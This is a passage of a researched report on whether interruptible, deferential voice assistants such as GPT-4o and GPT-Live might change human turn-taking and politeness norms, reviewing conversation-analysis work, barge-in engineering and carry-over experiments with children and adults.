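# Interruptible, deferential voice assistants and the norms of human conversation

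## What OpenAI warned about, and the conversational norm at stake

Voice assistants are programs that people talk to and that answer aloud. The newer ones run on large language models, reply about as fast as a person would, and stop mid-sentence when the user starts talking. In August 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, raised a possible side effect of letting users interrupt this way. It did so in the system card for GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech directly. A system card is a document that describes what a model can do, how its developer tested it and what risks it found.

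Section 5.1 of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers anthropomorphization (attributing human traits to something nonhuman) and emotional reliance (depending on an AI system for company or comfort to a degree that may harm the user). In it, OpenAI warns that extended interaction with the model "might influence social norms". As an example, it describes its models as "deferential, allowing users to interrupt and 'take the mic' at any time". OpenAI says that people expect this of an AI, but that it "would be anti-normative in human interactions".

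### What OpenAI wrote and what others read into it

Those two sentences are the whole warning, apart from a lead-in saying that socializing with a human-like model may have side effects on how people deal with each other. The example describes a machine and notes that a person who behaved like its user would be breaking a norm. Readers can easily infer from the lead-in that users will interrupt other people more, but OpenAI did not write that. It also did not specify which way norms might move or how much use counts as "extended".

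OpenAI reported no measurements to support the passage either. Elsewhere in the card it reported scores for refusals, performance across accents and persuasion, the last from a survey of more than 3,800 people. It did not report how often testers interrupted the model or how they talked to other people afterwards. The card mentions interruptions in one other place, as a technical weakness, citing anecdotal evidence that the model's safety behavior held up less well when someone interrupted it, on purpose or by accident, while it was speaking. The outside testing ran from early March to late June 2024, and only in the last of its four phases did testers (65 of them) hold real-time conversations through the phone app. That would have been a short time in which to look for a change in manners.

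The only tester remark that OpenAI quoted in this section of the card, "This is our last day together," concerns attachment to the model, which is a separate worry. But OpenAI did know that the model yields when interrupted. The card's credits list three "Interruptions leads", so staff had deliberately worked on this behavior.

Journalists soon added detail that the card lacked. By 10 August, two days after the card's date, people were sharing Popular Science's *Researchers worry about AI turning humans into jerks*. The article is more cautious than its headline, saying that "in theory" a user who gets used to talking with machines could start interjecting, interrupting and missing social cues, and could come across as awkward, impatient or rude. It also mentions reports of people berating their companion chatbots, which are not in the card. The Philippine Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers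 warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024), which embeds a post sharing the Popular Science piece, attributed to the card the prediction that people might come to treat each other as they treat chatbots and eventually break social norms face to face. This is a reasonable guess about what OpenAI had in mind, but it is not what OpenAI wrote. The difference matters for anyone looking for evidence, because "people will become ruder" is a much more definite claim than "norms might be influenced".

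### How people share the floor

Whether free interruption is "anti-normative" depends on what the norm is. The standard account comes from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), which is based on tape recordings of ordinary talk. It describes turn-taking, the largely unspoken practices by which speakers decide who talks next and when. Speakers take turns holding the floor, the right to speak at a given moment. The three sociologists started from the observation that, overwhelmingly, one person talks at a time, even though nobody sets the order or length of turns beforehand.

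In their model a turn is built from units: a word, a phrase, a clause or a sentence. Listeners can tell roughly where a unit is going and when it will be complete. Whoever has the floor has an exclusive right to it up to the end of the first unit. At that point the floor may pass to someone else, under three rules that apply in order:

1. If the speaker has picked the next person, for instance by asking her a question, she has both the right and the duty to speak.
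2. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the floor.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the same rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

Someone who starts talking in the middle of a unit is therefore taking a turn that the rules give to another person. Sacks and colleagues compared the system to an economy because people value turns, seek them and sometimes avoid them. The system also includes remedies for when it goes wrong. People say "excuse me" or complain about interruptions, and when two people talk at once, one of them stops early.

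*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the usual gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds. Preparing to say even a single word takes 600 milliseconds or more, so a listener has to start planning a reply while the other person is still speaking, and has to predict when that person will finish. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* cites a comparison of ten languages in which replies to yes-or-no questions came after 208 milliseconds on average, ranging from about 7 for Japanese speakers to about 469 for Danish speakers. A newer study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 milliseconds. GPT-4o's average response time is 320 milliseconds, according to OpenAI, which is within the ten-language range. The model therefore answers at about the speed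 a person does, but it differs from a person when both parties speak at once.

People constantly predict the end of a turn slightly too early and overlap with it. Schegloff's *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000) examines how they resolve these overlaps, beat by beat, with each beat lasting roughly a syllable. During the first beat, each speaker hears that the other is talking too. By the second, each can stop, carry on as before, or compete by getting louder, raising the pitch, stretching a sound or repeating a word. If one competes, the other usually drops out within a beat. The vast majority of overlaps end by the third beat.

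Some overlaps last longer because somebody badly wants the turn. In one of Schegloff's recordings, made in a used-furniture store in New York, a man called Mike wants to say that whoever broke a window could at least have told James, the building's janitor. He tries seven times while James and another man are talking. He abandons four attempts partway and pushes two through to the end, but nobody responds. On the seventh, he gets the sentence out mostly without overlap and receives a "Yeh". People compete for the floor and can lose, but a user can always take it from an assistant that stops whenever it is interrupted.

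### Interruption and cooperative overlap

People can talk at the same time without one interrupting the other. Interrupting means taking the floor from someone by starting to speak during their turn. In cooperative overlap, the second speaker talks over the first to agree, help or clarify, and the first speaker keeps the floor. A backchannel is a short sound or word, such as "mhmm", that shows someone is listening and not trying to take the floor.

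In an invented example of both kinds of overlap, Maya is telling her brother Tom about missing a train. "We ran the whole length of the platform, and the doors were just—" "Closing, oh no," says Tom, on top of her last word, and Maya goes straight on: "Closing, and the guard looked right at me and—" "Did you feed the cat?" says Tom. Maya stops. Tom spoke during her turn both times, with nearly the same timing, but his first remark helped her tell the story and his second ended it.

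Schegloff left several kinds of harmless overlap out of his account of how people compete for a turn: backchannels, small collisions at the end of a turn, cases where a speaker lets someone else supply a missing word or finish the sentence, and things people do in chorus, such as laughing or congratulating. He added that any of these can become competitive on a given occasion. Whether an overlap is harmless depends on what the speakers are doing with it, and they may disagree about that.

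### Is free interruption really against the norm?

OpenAI's premise is open to the objection that people constantly talk over each other and often enjoy it. One analysis of recorded conversations found overlap at about 40% of the points where the speaker changed, and concluded that people cannot be aiming at one speaker at a time. Levinson and Torreira replied that most of these overlaps are tiny, filling less than 5% of the stream of speech, because one of the speakers quickly gives up. They called interruption "a sanctionable breach of social mores, as every child learns".

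The cultural version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Tannen (1981), in *New York Jewish Conversational Style*, analyzed two and a half hours of talk among six people at a Thanksgiving dinner in California. Three of them, including Tannen herself, were New Yorkers of East European Jewish background, two were from Los Angeles, and one was from England. The New Yorkers overlapped to show interest, but the others took it as a lack of attention. When David, a sign-language interpreter from Los Angeles, was explaining his work, Tannen broke in with quick personal questions. He hesitated, she thought her question had been unclear, and she came in again even sooner, which made him hesitate more. When she used the same rapid questioning on a fellow New Yorker, he was briefly thrown but then joined in, and the two talked happily over each other.

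Later evidence supports this. Katherine Hilton, a linguist at Stanford, played scripted audio clips to 5,000 speakers of American English and found that listeners' own conversational styles affected whether they heard overlapping talk as interruptive or cooperative (Stanford News, *Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation*). In The Forward's *Is interrupting inherently Jewish (and inherently rude)?*, Tannen describes the overlapping style as common across Eastern Europe and the Levant but uncommon among Jews in the American South. The occasion also matters. Lee, Andrist and colleagues (2026), who design voice agents that can speak up before the user has finished, point out in *RESPOND* that an interruption that suits a brainstorming session may be intrusive in counseling.

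So no single rule forbids speaking while someone else speaks, and a warning that assistants will teach people to overlap would be a poor one. But OpenAI's example was about taking the floor, since it described users being able to "take the mic" and to do so "at any time". The card does not spell out that users can do this without consequence, but that follows from the model's deference, because the assistant does not raise its voice, object or think less of anyone. The New Yorkers at the dinner could not take the floor from one another so easily, because each could keep talking, and did. Schegloff makes a related point that even groups with a reputation for overlapping build their talk around one speaker at a time, which is clear from how they handle departures from that pattern.

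The human relationships most like a user's with a voice assistant are unequal. The sociologists Don Zimmerman and Candace West argued in the 1970s that interruption can be an exercise of power, in particular of men over women. Sacks and colleagues quote an anthropologist's account of a society in which people spoke in order of rank, and servants, women and others of low rank were supposed to stay silent in public until spoken to. Even there, juniors eventually got their turn, and they could flatly contradict a superior after opening with a formula of agreement. On this narrower reading the premise holds, because few human relationships give one side an unconditional right to the floor, and most people would not want ordinary conversation to resemble the ones that come close.

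In her essay *Don't Just Sit There*, Tannen argues that when someone talks along out of enthusiasm and an interruption results, the person who stopped created it. By that reasoning, an assistant that always stops would itself turn friendly overlap into interruption. *Everything Counts* (2025), a close study of recorded conversations with ChatGPT's voice, offers some evidence that this happens. It describes the assistant breaking off after any human talk that it detects. In one exchange, the user's only acknowledgment that did not stop it was a "oui" whispered too softly for it to pick up. A user who only meant to encourage the assistant thus takes the floor without wanting it. Counting how often users cut an assistant off will therefore overstate how often they mean to.

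### The four links

The worry in OpenAI's remark can be tested only as a causal chain with four links. First, the assistant always gives way. Second, the user gets used to interrupting. Third, the habit, or the expectation that others will yield, reaches the user's conversations with people, which this report calls carry-over. Fourth, this happens to enough people that the shared norm shifts. OpenAI asserted the first link and mentioned the fourth as a possibility, while the press supplied most of the second and third. No known study follows the same people through all four, so each link needs its own evidence, and any link can hold without the next. Someone may interrupt ChatGPT all day and still wait for a colleague to finish. Even if many people interrupt each other more, the norm could stay the same as long as the people they interrupt keep objecting.

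## How voice assistants give way, and how users treat them

Engineers call it barge-in when a user speaks over a voice system's output. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes a voice system in which playback must stop immediately once the user begins speaking. Developers deliberately build assistants to always give way, and they measure how quickly they do so in milliseconds.

### A barge-in, step by step

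In an invented example, Priya asks her phone how to poach an egg, and the full spoken answer would take 20 seconds. Six seconds in, the assistant has told her to simmer some water and is starting to mention vinegar when she says, "I haven't got any vinegar."

1. At 6.0 seconds, the software detects speech while the assistant is still talking. OpenAI's system for developers sends the app one signal when speech starts and another when it stops, according to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*.
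2. The microphone is also picking up the assistant's own voice from the loudspeaker, and perhaps a radio. The software subtracts the sound that it knows the phone is playing, then tries to tell Priya from other voices and background noise. If it fails, the assistant stops for nobody, which engineers call a false barge-in.
3. By about 6.2 seconds, the software should have worked out whether she wants the floor. If she had only said "mhmm", the assistant should have kept talking.
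4. The voice stops. Models produce speech faster than a phone plays it, so much of the remaining 14 seconds may already be waiting, and the app has to throw it away. The documentation of Pydantic, which makes a toolkit for building such assistants, warns that stopping the model is not enough to stop the voice.
5. The software cuts its record of the conversation back to what Priya heard. Otherwise the model would go on as if she already knew how long to cook the egg.
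6. At 7.5 seconds she finishes, and a moment later the assistant tells her that she can leave the vinegar out.

In tests of *OpenGlass* (2026), an assistant that answers questions about what is in a camera's view, the voice typically stopped 3.5 milliseconds after the interrupt, and switching to the new question added about 98 milliseconds.

The third step is difficult because an interruption and a backchannel can both be very short. In one test conversation from *τ-Voice* (2026), a simulated user cuts in with "Jigsaw first" and later says "mm-hmm". An assistant should stop for the first and keep talking through the second.

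The fifth step can also go wrong. Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, built a talking robot that had to estimate how much it had already said from the time elapsed and its average speaking rate. Once, it was about to suggest an item when the user said "okay". It resumed just after the item's name, and the user had to ask what it was. (It was a parachute.)

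The assistant stops every time Priya talks over it. If her brother had been explaining the recipe, he could have raised his voice at second 6 and finished his sentence about the vinegar, and Priya might have stopped talking instead.

A user who manages to interrupt an assistant may still get a poor answer. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan et al., 2026) interrupted real-time voice models partway through their replies and checked whether they took the new information into account. No model passed more than half the time. In a sample of 48 conversations, the researchers counted 92 failures with interruptions and 55 without. In one failure, the assistant acknowledges that the user is avoiding caffeine and then recommends a drink that contains it. These tests came out in April 2026, before OpenAI's current voice models, but they suggest that interrupting an assistant has made failures more likely, which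 may have taught some users to wait.

### From wakewords to full-duplex

To interrupt one of the first popular smart speakers, users had to remember and say its wakeword, the phrase that makes a device start listening, such as "Alexa". They were in effect calling the device by name before giving it an order.

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls the results "slow and stilted" and says information could get lost between the models.

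Advanced Voice Mode, which brought GPT-4o's speech to ChatGPT, used a single model to listen and speak but still worked in separate turns. It treated silence as a sign that the user had finished, so it could start talking when the user had only paused to think. *Everything Counts*, a close study of recorded conversations with ChatGPT's voice, infers from OpenAI's developer documentation that the mode treated any speech followed by a pause as a complete turn. That would explain why it stopped talking even when the user just said "uh huh".

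On 8 July 2026 OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live as the default. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it determines whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on another tool. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, also lists backchannels such as "hmm" among these actions. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a second model and keeps the conversation going while that model works.

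The French lab Kyutai released a full-duplex speech model, Moshi, in 2024, but OpenAI brought the technology to a mass audience. After matched conversations of five to ten minutes, human raters preferred the larger GPT-Live model to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time.

ChatGPT users can still choose the earlier voice modes, and outside developers have reasons to keep the older design of separate models for listening, thinking and speaking. *Agent in the middle*, a post on the blog howitships, explains that the howitships team considered GPT-Live for an assistant but rejected it because they would have had to rebuild the assistant's tools, memory and approval steps inside OpenAI's system. A person may therefore use several assistants in a day that respond differently to the same "mhmm".

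OpenAI reported at the launch that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features like Voice and Dictation. Dictation only turns speech into text, so its users have no spoken reply to interrupt. OpenAI did not say how many of the 150 million hold spoken conversations with the assistant or how often they interrupt it. The number of people who get practice at interrupting ChatGPT each week is therefore no higher than the reported figure, and probably much lower.

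### Deference in an assistant that can interrupt

GPT-Live can interrupt its user, but it is still deferential in the sense OpenAI used in the GPT-4o card, because the user can still take the floor. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) invites people trying the model to "Talk over it—naturally". According to the July announcement, the model will also stay quiet and listen if the user asks. Neither announcement describes it holding the floor when the user wants to speak.

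GPT-Live may even interrupt people less than its predecessors did. Speak, which makes a language-learning app, found in early tests that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often with the new model than with turn-based systems, because the model gave them more time to think. GPT-Live is therefore still deferential by the card's standard.

The main change is how the model handles cooperative overlap. OpenAI encourages people to laugh or use "short acknowledgments" while GPT-Live is talking. If the model reliably keeps talking through these, users can respond aloud as they listen, as they would with a friend, without interrupting it by accident. That makes the worry about interruption somewhat narrower than it was in 2024.

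Cao and colleagues' robot, Luna, was less deferential. They designed it after studying 246 interruptions in 15 YouTube videos of discussions, talk shows and White House press briefings. When disruptively interrupted, the speakers in the videos kept the floor 63 times and gave it up 65 times. If a user interrupted disruptively during the first five seconds of Luna's turn, the robot would say something like "Let me finish my thought", sum up the rest and then yield. If the user said its name or "stop", it yielded at once.

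Most users were content with this, but three of the 18 who remembered interrupting the robot wanted it to yield immediately every time. One participant, who thought of the robot as a tool, said that "my speech should take precedence over anything it says". A developer who hears that from customers has little reason to build an assistant that tries to keep talking when interrupted. But the researchers calculated that a robot that always yielded would have handled only 85% of the interruptions properly, compared with 94% for theirs, because it would have stopped for people who were merely agreeing with it.

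### How often people interrupt machines

The same study contains one of the few counts of how often people interrupt a machine in speech. Its 21 participants, aged 18 to 30, interrupted Luna 121 times in 206.59 minutes, or about once every 1.7 minutes. The researchers coded 92 of these interruptions as disruptive.

The researchers designed the study to provoke interruptions. In one task, participants had five minutes, with a countdown displayed, to choose seven of 15 items for surviving in a desert, while the robot tried to change their minds. In the other, they prepared a short talk on whether the US federal government should abolish capital punishment, and the robot took the opposite side. Twice in each task, the robot was set to keep talking for about a minute, once with disclaimers and once with an irrelevant story or facts. The researchers also gave it a feminine name and voice and had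 it look away while talking, because earlier research had found that people interrupt women more, especially women who avoid eye contact.

Two researchers independently sorted each interruption into agreement, assistance, clarification or disruption, and their classifications matched closely. Disruption included any attempt to take over the turn, disagree, change the subject or cut short unwanted information, so it was not necessarily rude. Of the 92 disruptive cases, 58 were questions, such as asking Luna's opinion about adding a pistol to the list. Thirteen of the 121 coded interruptions were backchannels like "yeah", which do not count as interruptions in the sense used here.

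Even with all this provocation, participants did not interrupt the robot especially often. Cao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people interrupted each other more than once a minute. Their own participants interrupted about 23 times per 100 robot replies. That is close to the figure in *SpokenUS* (2026), a simulator of people talking to voice systems, which cites a 2015 paper's estimate that users interrupt up to 25% of a spoken system's responses. Its simulated users interrupt to correct an error, to clear up confusion, or to move on once they have heard enough. People might well interrupt a slow-talking colleague for the same practical reasons.

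The second link in the chain depends on whether people interrupt more as they get used to an assistant that yields. A single lab session of about 45 minutes cannot answer that. An experiment by Cumbal and colleagues, which *Everything Counts* summarizes, comes closer. It compared a social agent that ignored interruptions with one that yielded immediately and one that acknowledged them, and found that the agent's approach affected how easily people interrupted it. So people do respond to how a machine handles interruptions, at least while they are talking to that machine.

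People may learn caution rather than boldness. *Everything Counts* examines video of museum visitors talking with a robot called Pepper in 2022, and of people using Advanced Voice Mode in 2025 while playing cards or reading the newspaper at home. In both settings, people adjusted how they talked because anything they said might trigger a response. The study also cites earlier work in which people learned to speak only during the short windows when a robot could hear them. The study closely analyzes selected moments, so it can show that people do this but not how often.

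Some of Cao and colleagues' participants felt uncomfortable stopping the robot by saying its name or "stop", because it would be rude to do that to a person. One daily user of voice assistants began almost every request with the robot's name, "Luna", and when interrupting would say the name and wait for silence before going on. The researchers saw this in others too. These users had carried over the habit of using a wakeword from voice assistants, and it made their conversations with the robot stiffer.

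### How politely people address machines

Much larger datasets exist on tone, but most come from text, where neither side can talk over the other. They are only indirect evidence about the second link, since they show whether people drop their usual courtesies with a machine.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analyzed 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from April and May 2026. An AI model gave the user's side of each conversation one of five labels. It labeled 81.5% blunt, meaning the user gave terse commands or made requests without softening them, and didn't acknowledge the answers. Another 11.6% were neutral. In the 5.6% labeled polite, the user wrote words such as "please" or "thank you", hedged requests or showed appreciation. The user was rude in 0.9% of conversations and excessively polite or apologetic in 0.4%.

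People describe themselves quite differently. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) came out in the same month as the analysis, and its title gives the survey result. "Speaking" may well include typing here.

Both figures could be right, because the survey counts people and the logs count conversations. If every user said "please" in one conversation out of 18, about 5.6% of logged conversations would be polite, yet every user could truthfully claim to say it. A Talker Research poll of 2,000 US office workers who use AI found a similar gap, with 86% saying "please" and "thank you" to it but only 27% doing so every time. The logs also cover Claude's users, who are not a sample of the British public, and heavy users count for more in logs than in surveys. People may also tell a pollster what sounds good. Because each conversation gets only one label, a long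 chat full of bare commands could count as blunt despite a "thanks" at the end.

The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, 43% said they "regularly" say "please" or "thank you", according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. In a poll of 1,500 British adults reported in IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026), 26% said they thank assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and 23% said they thank tools such as ChatGPT. Only this last survey singles out voice assistants, and it suggests that people treat them much like other AI tools.

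Rudeness, too, is more common when measured by person than by conversation. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reported that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. A user who has done so only once still counts toward that third but adds just one conversation to the 0.9%.

People seem to be brusque with AI far more often than hostile. It is less clear whether they grow brusquer with practice. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, cite one study in which people's politeness toward AI faded during an interaction, and faster than it does between people. They cite another in which users were more direct with AI and kept their softer phrasing for humans. The first finding supports the idea that people get used to dropping their manners, though only within an interaction. The second suggests that they have separate manners for AI and for people.

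Some users worry that being rude to a voice assistant could carry over into how they talk to people. One office worker in Talker Research's poll explained, "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot."

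## Whether manners learned with assistants carry over to people

People may have one set of manners, which practice anywhere can improve or spoil, or they may have separate manners for machines. The office worker who says "please" to AI to avoid becoming rude assumes the first. Researchers have a theory for each possibility, and whether manners carry over, the third link in the chain, depends largely on which theory is closer to the truth.

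### One set of manners or two

According to media equivalence theories, the best known of which is "computers are social actors", people who sense something human in a machine automatically apply to it the social rules they use with each other. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists turn-taking among the habits that people are supposed to bring to machines. The theory describes habits carrying over from people to machines, whereas the worry about assistants is that habits will carry over in the other direction. But if people use the same habits with both, getting used to interrupting an assistant could change how they treat a colleague.

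According to routinized interaction theories, people develop scripts for dealing with technology, based on their experience of it and what they expect it to understand. On this view, practice interrupting an assistant would change only their script for assistants.

*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared the two theories by having American adults and children aged 7 to 12 talk to an Amazon Echo and to a human experimenter. The experimenter followed a script, so both asked the same questions and misheard the answers equally often, about one time in six. Participants drew out their sentences more and spoke at a higher pitch with the Echo than with the experimenter. Children raised their pitch more than adults did, especially after the Echo had misheard them.

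This supports the idea of separate scripts, but only for how people's speech sounds. The researchers think participants were trying to make themselves clear to a listener they expected to misunderstand them. People will have less reason to do that as speech recognition improves. Someone can also use a special voice for a device and still pick up habits from it.

Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, studied manners more directly by surveying and observing 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. They expected to find that the way people treat assistants affects how they treat each other, but they did not find this, according to their university's announcement, *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (BYU, 2019).

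If people had only one set of manners, those who were curt with Siri should have tended to be curt with other people too. The study found no such link, which is some evidence that people have separate manners for assistants. But it measured people only once, so it cannot show whether their manners are changing. Even a link would have been hard to interpret, since rude people may be rude to everyone. The study also measured politeness in general, so it cannot show whether people who talk over assistants also talk over their friends.

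Burton and Gaskin studied young adults, whose habits are mostly formed, and thought children would give different results. They also expected a much stronger effect from a more humanlike device, such as Vector, a small robot with expressive eyes and arm-like parts. ChatGPT's voice lacks these features, but it converses at about the speed of a person, which Siri and Alexa could not do in 2019. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that habits carry over more easily between situations that seem alike. If so, studies of older assistants will understate the risk from newer ones.

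### The "bungo" experiment

The closest test of interrupting is *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which used a made-up word to test whether children would learn a way of speaking from a machine and then use it with people. The 22 children, aged 5 to 10, had all used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa before.

Each child first chatted with a cartoon robot or cactus on a tablet. A hidden researcher supplied the character's lines, which software read out in a synthetic voice. The character said that it sometimes started speaking very slowly, and that the child could say "bungo" to remind it to speed up. After a few minutes, it slowed to about a fifth of normal speed.

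Fourteen children said "bungo" the first time this happened, and the other eight needed one to three reminders. They often cut in before the character had finished its sentence. One called out "Bungo!" while it was slowly speaking an invitation to play a video game.

The children then had four more conversations in which the other party slowed down. Nobody reminded them of the word.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
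|---|---|
| A second cartoon character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| A researcher the child did not know | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children used the word matter-of-factly with the second character. Adults in Cao and colleagues' study likewise brought their wakeword habits from voice assistants to a robot, so habits seem to transfer quite easily between machines.

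Eleven of the 13 children who said "bungo" to a parent in the lab did so playfully or affectionately. One boy got his mother to speed up, then grinned and began to talk slowly himself. She said "bungo", and he gave the character's stock reply, thanking her for the reminder. A girl whose parent slowed down mid-anecdote immediately shouted the word and said, "I'm just going to start yelling that now."

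Not every child enjoyed it. Six expressed surprise or skepticism that a parent was behaving like the characters, and two were frustrated. One of the frustrated children told her mother that she was turning into the robots, then looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?"

The children were much more restrained with the researcher. Most waited while she labored through a question and then answered it. Some smirked or exchanged looks with their parents, so they had probably noticed how strangely she was talking. Hiniker said in a University of Washington article (2021) that they had fallen back on the "norm of not interrupting someone who's talking to you".

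That is good evidence that children can learn a routine from a machine and still judge whom to use it with. It is less reassuring about families. At home the day after the lab session, one mother slowed down while talking with her husband and daughter. He did not notice, but the girl said the word (or something close to it) and laughed that her father did not understand. The family enjoyed this, but the girl was still using a habit learned from a machine in a conversation with people.

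The experiment is not quite a test of interruption, though. A child who says "bungo" is asking the speaker to continue, but faster. The character thanked the child and could then finish what it was saying, so a child who said the word in mid-sentence took only a brief turn. In the example of Maya's missed train, this is closer to Tom supplying a word than to his asking about the cat. Hiniker and colleagues also counted how many children used the word, not how many interrupted, and some children waited until the end of a sentence to say it.

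Because "bungo" is an invented word, the children must have learned it during the study. But without a control group, the researchers could not tell whether children would have learned it as readily from a person, or whether these children interrupted their parents' slow speech more than untrained children would have.

The order of the conversations may also have mattered. The researcher always talked with the children after the parent did and slowed down for only three questions, by which time some children may have tired of the game. The results from home come from parents' emails about conversations that nobody else observed. The lab session lasted about 46 minutes on average, which is too short to form much of a habit. The character also explicitly taught the children its word, whereas ChatGPT's users would have to pick up the habit of interrupting without anyone suggesting it. Hiniker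 thought that assistants might still influence children's language or tone in subtler ways.

### Wakewords and requests

In *Fresh Start*, Wen, Hanson and colleagues (2023) report an experiment that compared three groups of adults. The 69 participants, nearly all science and engineering students, each handled ten pretend food orders. For each order, they told a humanoid robot called Pepper to pass a dish to the kitchen, then told one of two human teammates where to deliver it. One group had to start every instruction to the robot with "Hey Pepper", another with "Excuse me Pepper", and the third with "Pepper, please". Participants could speak to the teammates however they liked.

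The researchers counted how many requests were indirect. "Could you send a cheeseburger?" is indirect, because it is literally a question about what the listener can do, while "Send a cheeseburger" is direct. Indirect requests usually sound more polite, but the researchers also counted "I need a cheeseburger" as indirect, and it may not sound more polite.

The wakeword strongly affected how people spoke to the robot. On average, participants made 74% of their requests indirectly after "Excuse me Pepper" and 68% after "Hey Pepper", but only 27% after "Pepper, please". People naturally followed "Pepper, please" with a command.

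Having to say "Pepper, please" did not appear to make people give their human teammates more commands. All three groups made between 74% and 86% of their requests to people indirectly, and the Bayes factor for an effect of the wakeword was 0.211.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here it is the probability of the results if the wakeword affects how people speak to their teammates, divided by their probability if it does not:

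Bayes factor = P(results | the wakeword matters) / P(results | the wakeword does not matter)

A Bayes factor of 1 would favor neither hypothesis. Wen and colleagues treated 3 or more as at least moderate evidence for an effect, a third or less as at least moderate evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive. Their Bayes factor was 0.211, which means the results were about 4.7 times as probable if the wakeword made no difference. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of an effect at about 17%. A nonsignificant result from an ordinary significance test could not have supported "no carry-over" in this way, because such a test does not measure evidence for the absence of an effect.

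The word "please" did carry over. People who had to say it to the robot used it in 45.7% of what they said to their teammates, compared with 14.4% for those who said "Hey Pepper" (Bayes factor about 7). This finding is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the Bayes factor across all three groups was only 2.4, which is inconclusive.

Wen, Barton and colleagues (2022) had earlier run an online experiment with 90 people using typed messages. There, too, requiring "please" led people to use the word more with each other. But the wakeword also changed how indirectly they phrased requests to human teammates, which it did not do in person.

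The researchers suggested two reasons for the difference. The online participants may not have believed that their "human" teammates were human, in which case they would have treated everyone in the chat as part of the same machine. Or people may be more polite when others are physically in the room, however they have just been speaking to a robot. The figures fit this second explanation, since online participants had made only 6% to 44% of their requests to people indirectly, depending on the wakeword. It would also fit the children's patience with the researcher who sat in front of them. Talking over someone is mostly a problem in speech, so the in-person result is more relevant here, but habits learned with assistants may carry over more to phone calls than to conversations in a shared room.

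Neither version could have detected a change in interrupting. In person, participants usually spoke one sentence at a time, and the teammate then left on the delivery, so there was hardly anything to interrupt. The whole task took five to seven minutes. Every group also had to use a wakeword, so the experiment cannot show whether using one at all makes people ruder.

### Magic Word and Pretty Please

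Companies acted on worries about children's manners before most of this evidence existed. In April 2018, Amazon announced Magic Word, a feature of its children's service that offers "positive reinforcement" when a child says "please" to Alexa (Amazon, 2018). Google followed in November with Pretty Please, which often answers a "please" or "thank you" with a remark such as "Thanks for asking so nicely." *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays* (Rincon, 2018) recommended the feature to adults as well.

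Williams, Grollman and colleagues report in *Excuse Me, Robot* that Amazon first developed a mode in which requests failed without a "please", and switched to praising its use after hearing that the mode would probably backfire. The researchers doubted that praise would work much better, because "please" at the start of a request tends to introduce a command, and previous research had found that people consider such requests less polite. One of Google's examples, "Hey Google, please set a timer for 5 minutes", has this form.

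Williams and colleagues favored changing the wakeword to "Excuse me", but their evidence for this was weak. In a test with 30 students who each placed four orders, those who said "Excuse me" made an average of 3.73 indirect requests to the robot, compared with 2.33 for those who said "Hey" (Bayes factor 2.49). A larger experiment by Wen and colleagues later found moderate evidence that the two wakewords do not differ in their effect.

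The carry-over of "please" to human teammates gives parents some reason to think that Magic Word and Pretty Please could work. A child who gets into the habit of saying "please" to Alexa may well say it more at the dinner table. Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that bluntness towards the robot would not carry over to people. But the adults in their study had to say the word every time, whereas the two features only reward it, and no experiment described here tested either feature.

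Many children may already think courtesy to a device matters. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) surveyed and interviewed Scottish children aged 6 to 11 and found that they thought it was wrong to be rude to assistants.

Both features reward polite wording but do nothing about interrupting. A child could cut Alexa off in the middle of a story with "Alexa, please play a song" and be praised for it. Hiniker and colleagues list waiting for an opening, instead of interrupting, among the habits that assistants might teach. An assistant could teach this by finishing its sentence before it answers a child who has cut in. Designers would have to be careful about how it objected, however. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which an assistant rebuked adults for leaving out "please". The adults said it more often but liked the assistant less.

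### Harsh emails and borrowed words

A more recent experiment found that hostility towards AI may affect how people write to each other. For *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited Americans who supervise others at work. The participants used ChatGPT to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and then to get advice on a related ethical dilemma. The researchers told some to praise ChatGPT's answers, some to blame it and say it should be ashamed, some to express anger, and some to stay neutral.

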